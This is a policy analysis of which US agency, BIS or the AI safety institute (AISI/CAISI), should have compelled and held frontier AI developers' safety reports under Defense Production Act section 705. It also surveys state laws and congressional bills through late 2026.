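CAISI's position became less secure in 2026. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passed such a bill, the center would have no statute of its own to protect it. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and NIST's director took over temporarily.

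ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that by November the "tiny" center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center may still have been testing models well, but outsiders could no longer check. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the story, used a new name for the center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and added that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. O'Brien and colleagues had wanted a coordinator that no single party could influence too much, and by late 2026 it was doubtful that the center met that requirement.

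None of this shows that BIS would have done better. Trump revoked the order before the quarterly reports began, so BIS could not learn from them in the way Bullock had expected.

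## Which agency could compel the reports and keep them confidential?

Kelly said the reports went to BIS because the bureau held the regulatory role under the DPA. BIS held that role only because the Commerce Department had assigned it, and Commerce could most likely have assigned it to NIST instead.

### How BIS got the power

Section 705 of the DPA gives its powers to the President and mentions neither agency. The section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the DPA. In 2003, Congress added that the power covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defense.

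According to BIS's notice in the Federal Register, a 2012 order, Executive Order 13603, gave the Commerce Department the power to compel reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA), and Commerce then delegated that power to BIS. In 2023, President Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to use the DPA to require reports from AI developers.

Nothing in section 705 would have stopped the Secretary from choosing NIST. The section does not reserve the power for regulators, and Commerce had already delegated it to one of its own agencies. Presidents have also delegated DPA powers widely. In 2020, President Trump gave some of them to the departments of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, and to the International Development Finance Corporation, which finances private projects abroad. If Commerce's lawyers had found an obstacle in Executive Order 13603, Biden could have removed it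 in his own order.

The practical obstacles were more serious. Section 705 requires regulations to ensure that a competent authority defines an inquiry's scope and purpose before anyone uses the power. BIS already had regulations for industrial surveys. It also had a valid clearance number from the Office of Management and Budget, and without one the government cannot penalize people for ignoring a survey. BIS was a sensible choice in October 2023, when the reporting had to start within 90 days and AISI did not yet exist. By September 2024 those reasons had mostly gone, because AISI was running and BIS was writing new regulations anyway.

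Section 705 also requires an assurance that no federal agency already has "adequate and authoritative data" on the subject. A developer that had let AISI test its model could have argued that BIS was asking for information the government already had. The argument would probably have failed for most questions, because AISI tested few models and its results could not replace a company's own. But the requirement still gave Commerce a legal reason to have BIS check with AISI before sending out questions.

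### Penalties for refusing

Under section 705, anyone who willfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a person defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can treat further refusal as contempt. The "well-resourced technology companies" that BIS expected to report could easily afford a $10,000 fine, but the risk of a prison sentence or a court order might persuade them to comply.

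These penalties would also have applied to reports that AISI demanded under section 705. Neither agency would have gone to court by itself, because the DPA puts all litigation under the Attorney General's control. BIS had more practice than AISI at dealing with companies that resist, since it enforces export controls, but this advantage was modest because there were so few companies to pursue.

### Whether confidentiality would follow the reports

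Section 705(d) bars the government from disclosing information obtained under section 705 if the President deems it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. The President can lift this restriction by determining that secrecy is contrary to the interest of the national defense. Anyone who willfully violates it faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company official who willfully refuses to report.

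BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted under the proposed rule as confidential, citing section 702.3 of its survey regulations, so companies would not have had to request this protection. AISI would have needed a similar regulation to make the same promise, but without one, a company could still have secured the protection by requesting it.

The statute protects information according to how the government obtained it, not which agency holds it. This matters for comparing the ways in which a red-team result could have reached AISI:

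| How AISI gets the result | Could the government compel it? | Would section 705(d) protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI demands it under section 705 | Yes, if Commerce delegates the power | Yes |
| BIS demands it and passes it on | Yes | Yes, most likely |
| The developer volunteers it to AISI | No | No |

Other laws protect trade secrets that companies volunteer to the government, so the bottom row does not mean AISI could have freely published what companies gave it. But a developer worried about confidentiality had some reason to prefer a compulsory demand.

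It is less certain that BIS could have passed the reports on at all. Section 705(d) does not define "disclosed", and a cautious lawyer might read the word to include showing a report to another agency. The section's history suggests a narrower reading. From 1953 to 1992, a separate paragraph in it barred disclosure of data collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, a price-control agency, "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress was evidently able to ban sharing between agencies explicitly when it wanted to, and the surviving language contains no such ban.

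BIS's ordinary work supports the same reading. The bureau surveys industries at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and others, and adjusts some questions to "the needs of the partner agency". That would be strange if partner agencies could learn nothing from the answers, although BIS may give them summaries instead of individual companies' replies. So sharing the reports with AISI was probably lawful, but the rule should have said so explicitly. Developers would then have known who would read their reports, and BIS's lawyers would not have had to settle the question when an alarming result arrived.

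Confidentiality law would have done little to prevent theft. Its penalties apply to people who willfully disclose information, not to a careless official or a foreign hacker. Every extra office that stored the reports would have given thieves another target. That was a reason to let AISI's staff read sensitive material on BIS's systems instead of sending them copies.

### Would developers have held back from an export-control agency?

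BIS could have used safety reports to design export controls. If a developer disclosed that its model was unusually good at hacking, the bureau might have restricted foreign access to the model. A developer that feared this would have had a reason to answer narrowly and leave out the doubts and odd results that a specialist would most want to see.

Mozilla came close to raising this worry when it warned in its comment against export controls on open-source AI. Among developers, OpenAI came closest, asking BIS to use the information only to ensure the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. That limit would have ruled out using reports to justify export restrictions. But Bullock, who described the request, did not connect it with export controls, and OpenAI may have had other uses in mind. There is no good evidence that developers gave BIS guarded answers in 2024.

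The worry was still reasonable. Section 705(d) limits disclosure but not the government's internal use of the information, so BIS could have shown a report to its own export-control staff. BIS also did not keep the subjects strictly apart in its existing surveys, most of which ask companies about export controls.

In 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic, a step that the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called unprecedented. A bipartisan group of House members asked what standards and evidentiary thresholds had led to the decision, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. The quarterly reports never began, so they cannot have prompted the decision. That weakens the case that withholding reports from BIS would have protected developers from export controls.

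Sending the reports to AISI would have helped only if AISI had then kept them from BIS. Both agencies answered to the same Secretary, who could presumably have told AISI to hand over a result. A binding rule against using safety reports for export controls would have reassured developers more than a change of recipient, and it would have worked with either agency. But if a company had reported that its model could help build a biological weapon, the government might have had a very good reason to restrict exports of the model, and the rule would have barred it from using the report to do so.

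### Would compulsory reporting have spoiled AISI's voluntary work?

AISI tested models with developers' permission. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that companies might be less wary of AISI because it was not a regulator. If it had also been able to demand reports under threat of prosecution, companies might have become more careful about what they showed its testers.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. BIS sent its mandatory survey in January 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic still signed testing agreements with AISI that August, so one Commerce agency's demands did not deter them from cooperating with another. We don't know whether they would have cooperated as readily if AISI itself had made the demands. A tester who finds something worrying during a voluntary exercise can ask the company about it, and the company may answer more freely if the same person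 will not be judging whether its quarterly report was complete.

Commerce could have reduced the problem by leaving BIS to demand the reports and pursue late or missing ones, even if AISI read them. Developers would still have known that AISI saw their reports, but any threats would have come from BIS.

Keeping AISI free of legal powers also did not guarantee that companies would feel free to refuse its requests. In 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Five senators complained in a letter that its standards were unclear (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). When OpenAI agreed to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, the Center for American Progress put "voluntarily" in quotation marks, arguing that OpenAI had certainly noticed what the government had done to Anthropic. Companies that expect the government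 to punish refusal are under pressure to cooperate, even if the agency they deal with has no legal powers.

### Did the DPA allow the reports at all?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the DPA was a Korean War statute for emergencies and that AI was not an emergency. It also argued that the government had no clear authority to require indefinite reporting from AI developers, and that the requirement would put proprietary information at risk. Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at the foundation, wanted the government to collaborate with companies instead.

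Bullock replied that this was a fair policy objection but a weak legal one. The DPA does not limit industrial surveys to one-off studies, and it does not limit its other powers to military production. It defines "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. Presidents of both parties had used the statute for purposes well outside arms production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock also quoted the former federal judge Jamie Baker, who had predicted "challenge and controversy" if the government used section 705 on AI companies but considered the authority strong.

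Bullock's legal argument is stronger. President George H.W. Bush complained in 1992 that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on American business owners. In 2003, Congress wrote industry studies into the section without confining them to emergencies. But some of BIS's questions were easier to justify than others. A count of computing clusters is plainly part of an industry study, but a test of whether a model can copy itself fits less easily, and BIS would have had to explain how the answer helped it administer the DPA. It could have relied more on homeland security, which is part of the statutory definition and describes the danger from biological weapons better than the competitiveness of defense suppliers does.

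Sending the reports to AISI instead would not have met the foundation's objection, because AISI would also have needed section 705 to compel anyone to report. It might even have strengthened the objection, because reports to a safety institute look less like an industry study, and more like safety regulation, than reports to a bureau that surveys the defense industry. Voluntary reporting to AISI, which is closer to what Kimbrell wanted, would have removed the objection, but it would have let each company decide what to leave out.

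No court ruled on the question. Bullock thought only a company subject to the rule could realistically have sued, and none of the leading developers seemed inclined to. The rule was more vulnerable to a new president than to a lawsuit.

### What the revocation ended

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, he removed the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports. BIS could still survey industries, probably including AI developers, because its power to do so came from Section 705 and Executive Order 13603, which did not depend on Biden's order. The confidentiality of the answers companies had given in 2024 did not depend on that order either.

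BIS never finished the rule, so companies were never required to report quarterly. A final rule might have outlasted Biden's order for a while. BIS based the proposal on the DPA and Executive Order 13603 as well as on Biden's order, and agencies usually have to follow a formal process to repeal a regulation. The proposal also set its own thresholds and defined the companies it covered without referring to Biden's order, so companies could still have worked out whether they had to report.

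A reporting duty created by one president's order was easy for the next president to abandon, whether the reports went to AISI or BIS. Bullock had already written that, in an ideal world, Congress would explicitly authorize the reporting.

### Who receives reports under newer laws

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI before Congress did. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sends reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers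 from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Neither California nor New York had an equivalent of AISI. Both used an existing department that could respond to emergencies or enforce rules, much as Commerce had used BIS, and both will have to find people who understand the reports. Both set faster timetables than BIS did. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

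In Congress, the preferred recipient has changed within a few months. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) discusses a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have settled the choice between BIS and AISI by moving CAISI (AISI's successor) out of NIST and giving the testing body a partly regulatory role. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, does not mention CAISI, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, and instead gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Developers would report critical safety incidents to that official, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that BIS had proposed. It went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Trahan has since produced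 a revised version.

By December, two more proposals were competing with the earlier one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing.

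The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in combining expertise with legal power. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. CAISI could order developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep a given level of human oversight. Companies would also have to report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the announcement doesn't specify which office would receive those reports.

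None of the three was law by 5 December 2026. SAFE was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it.
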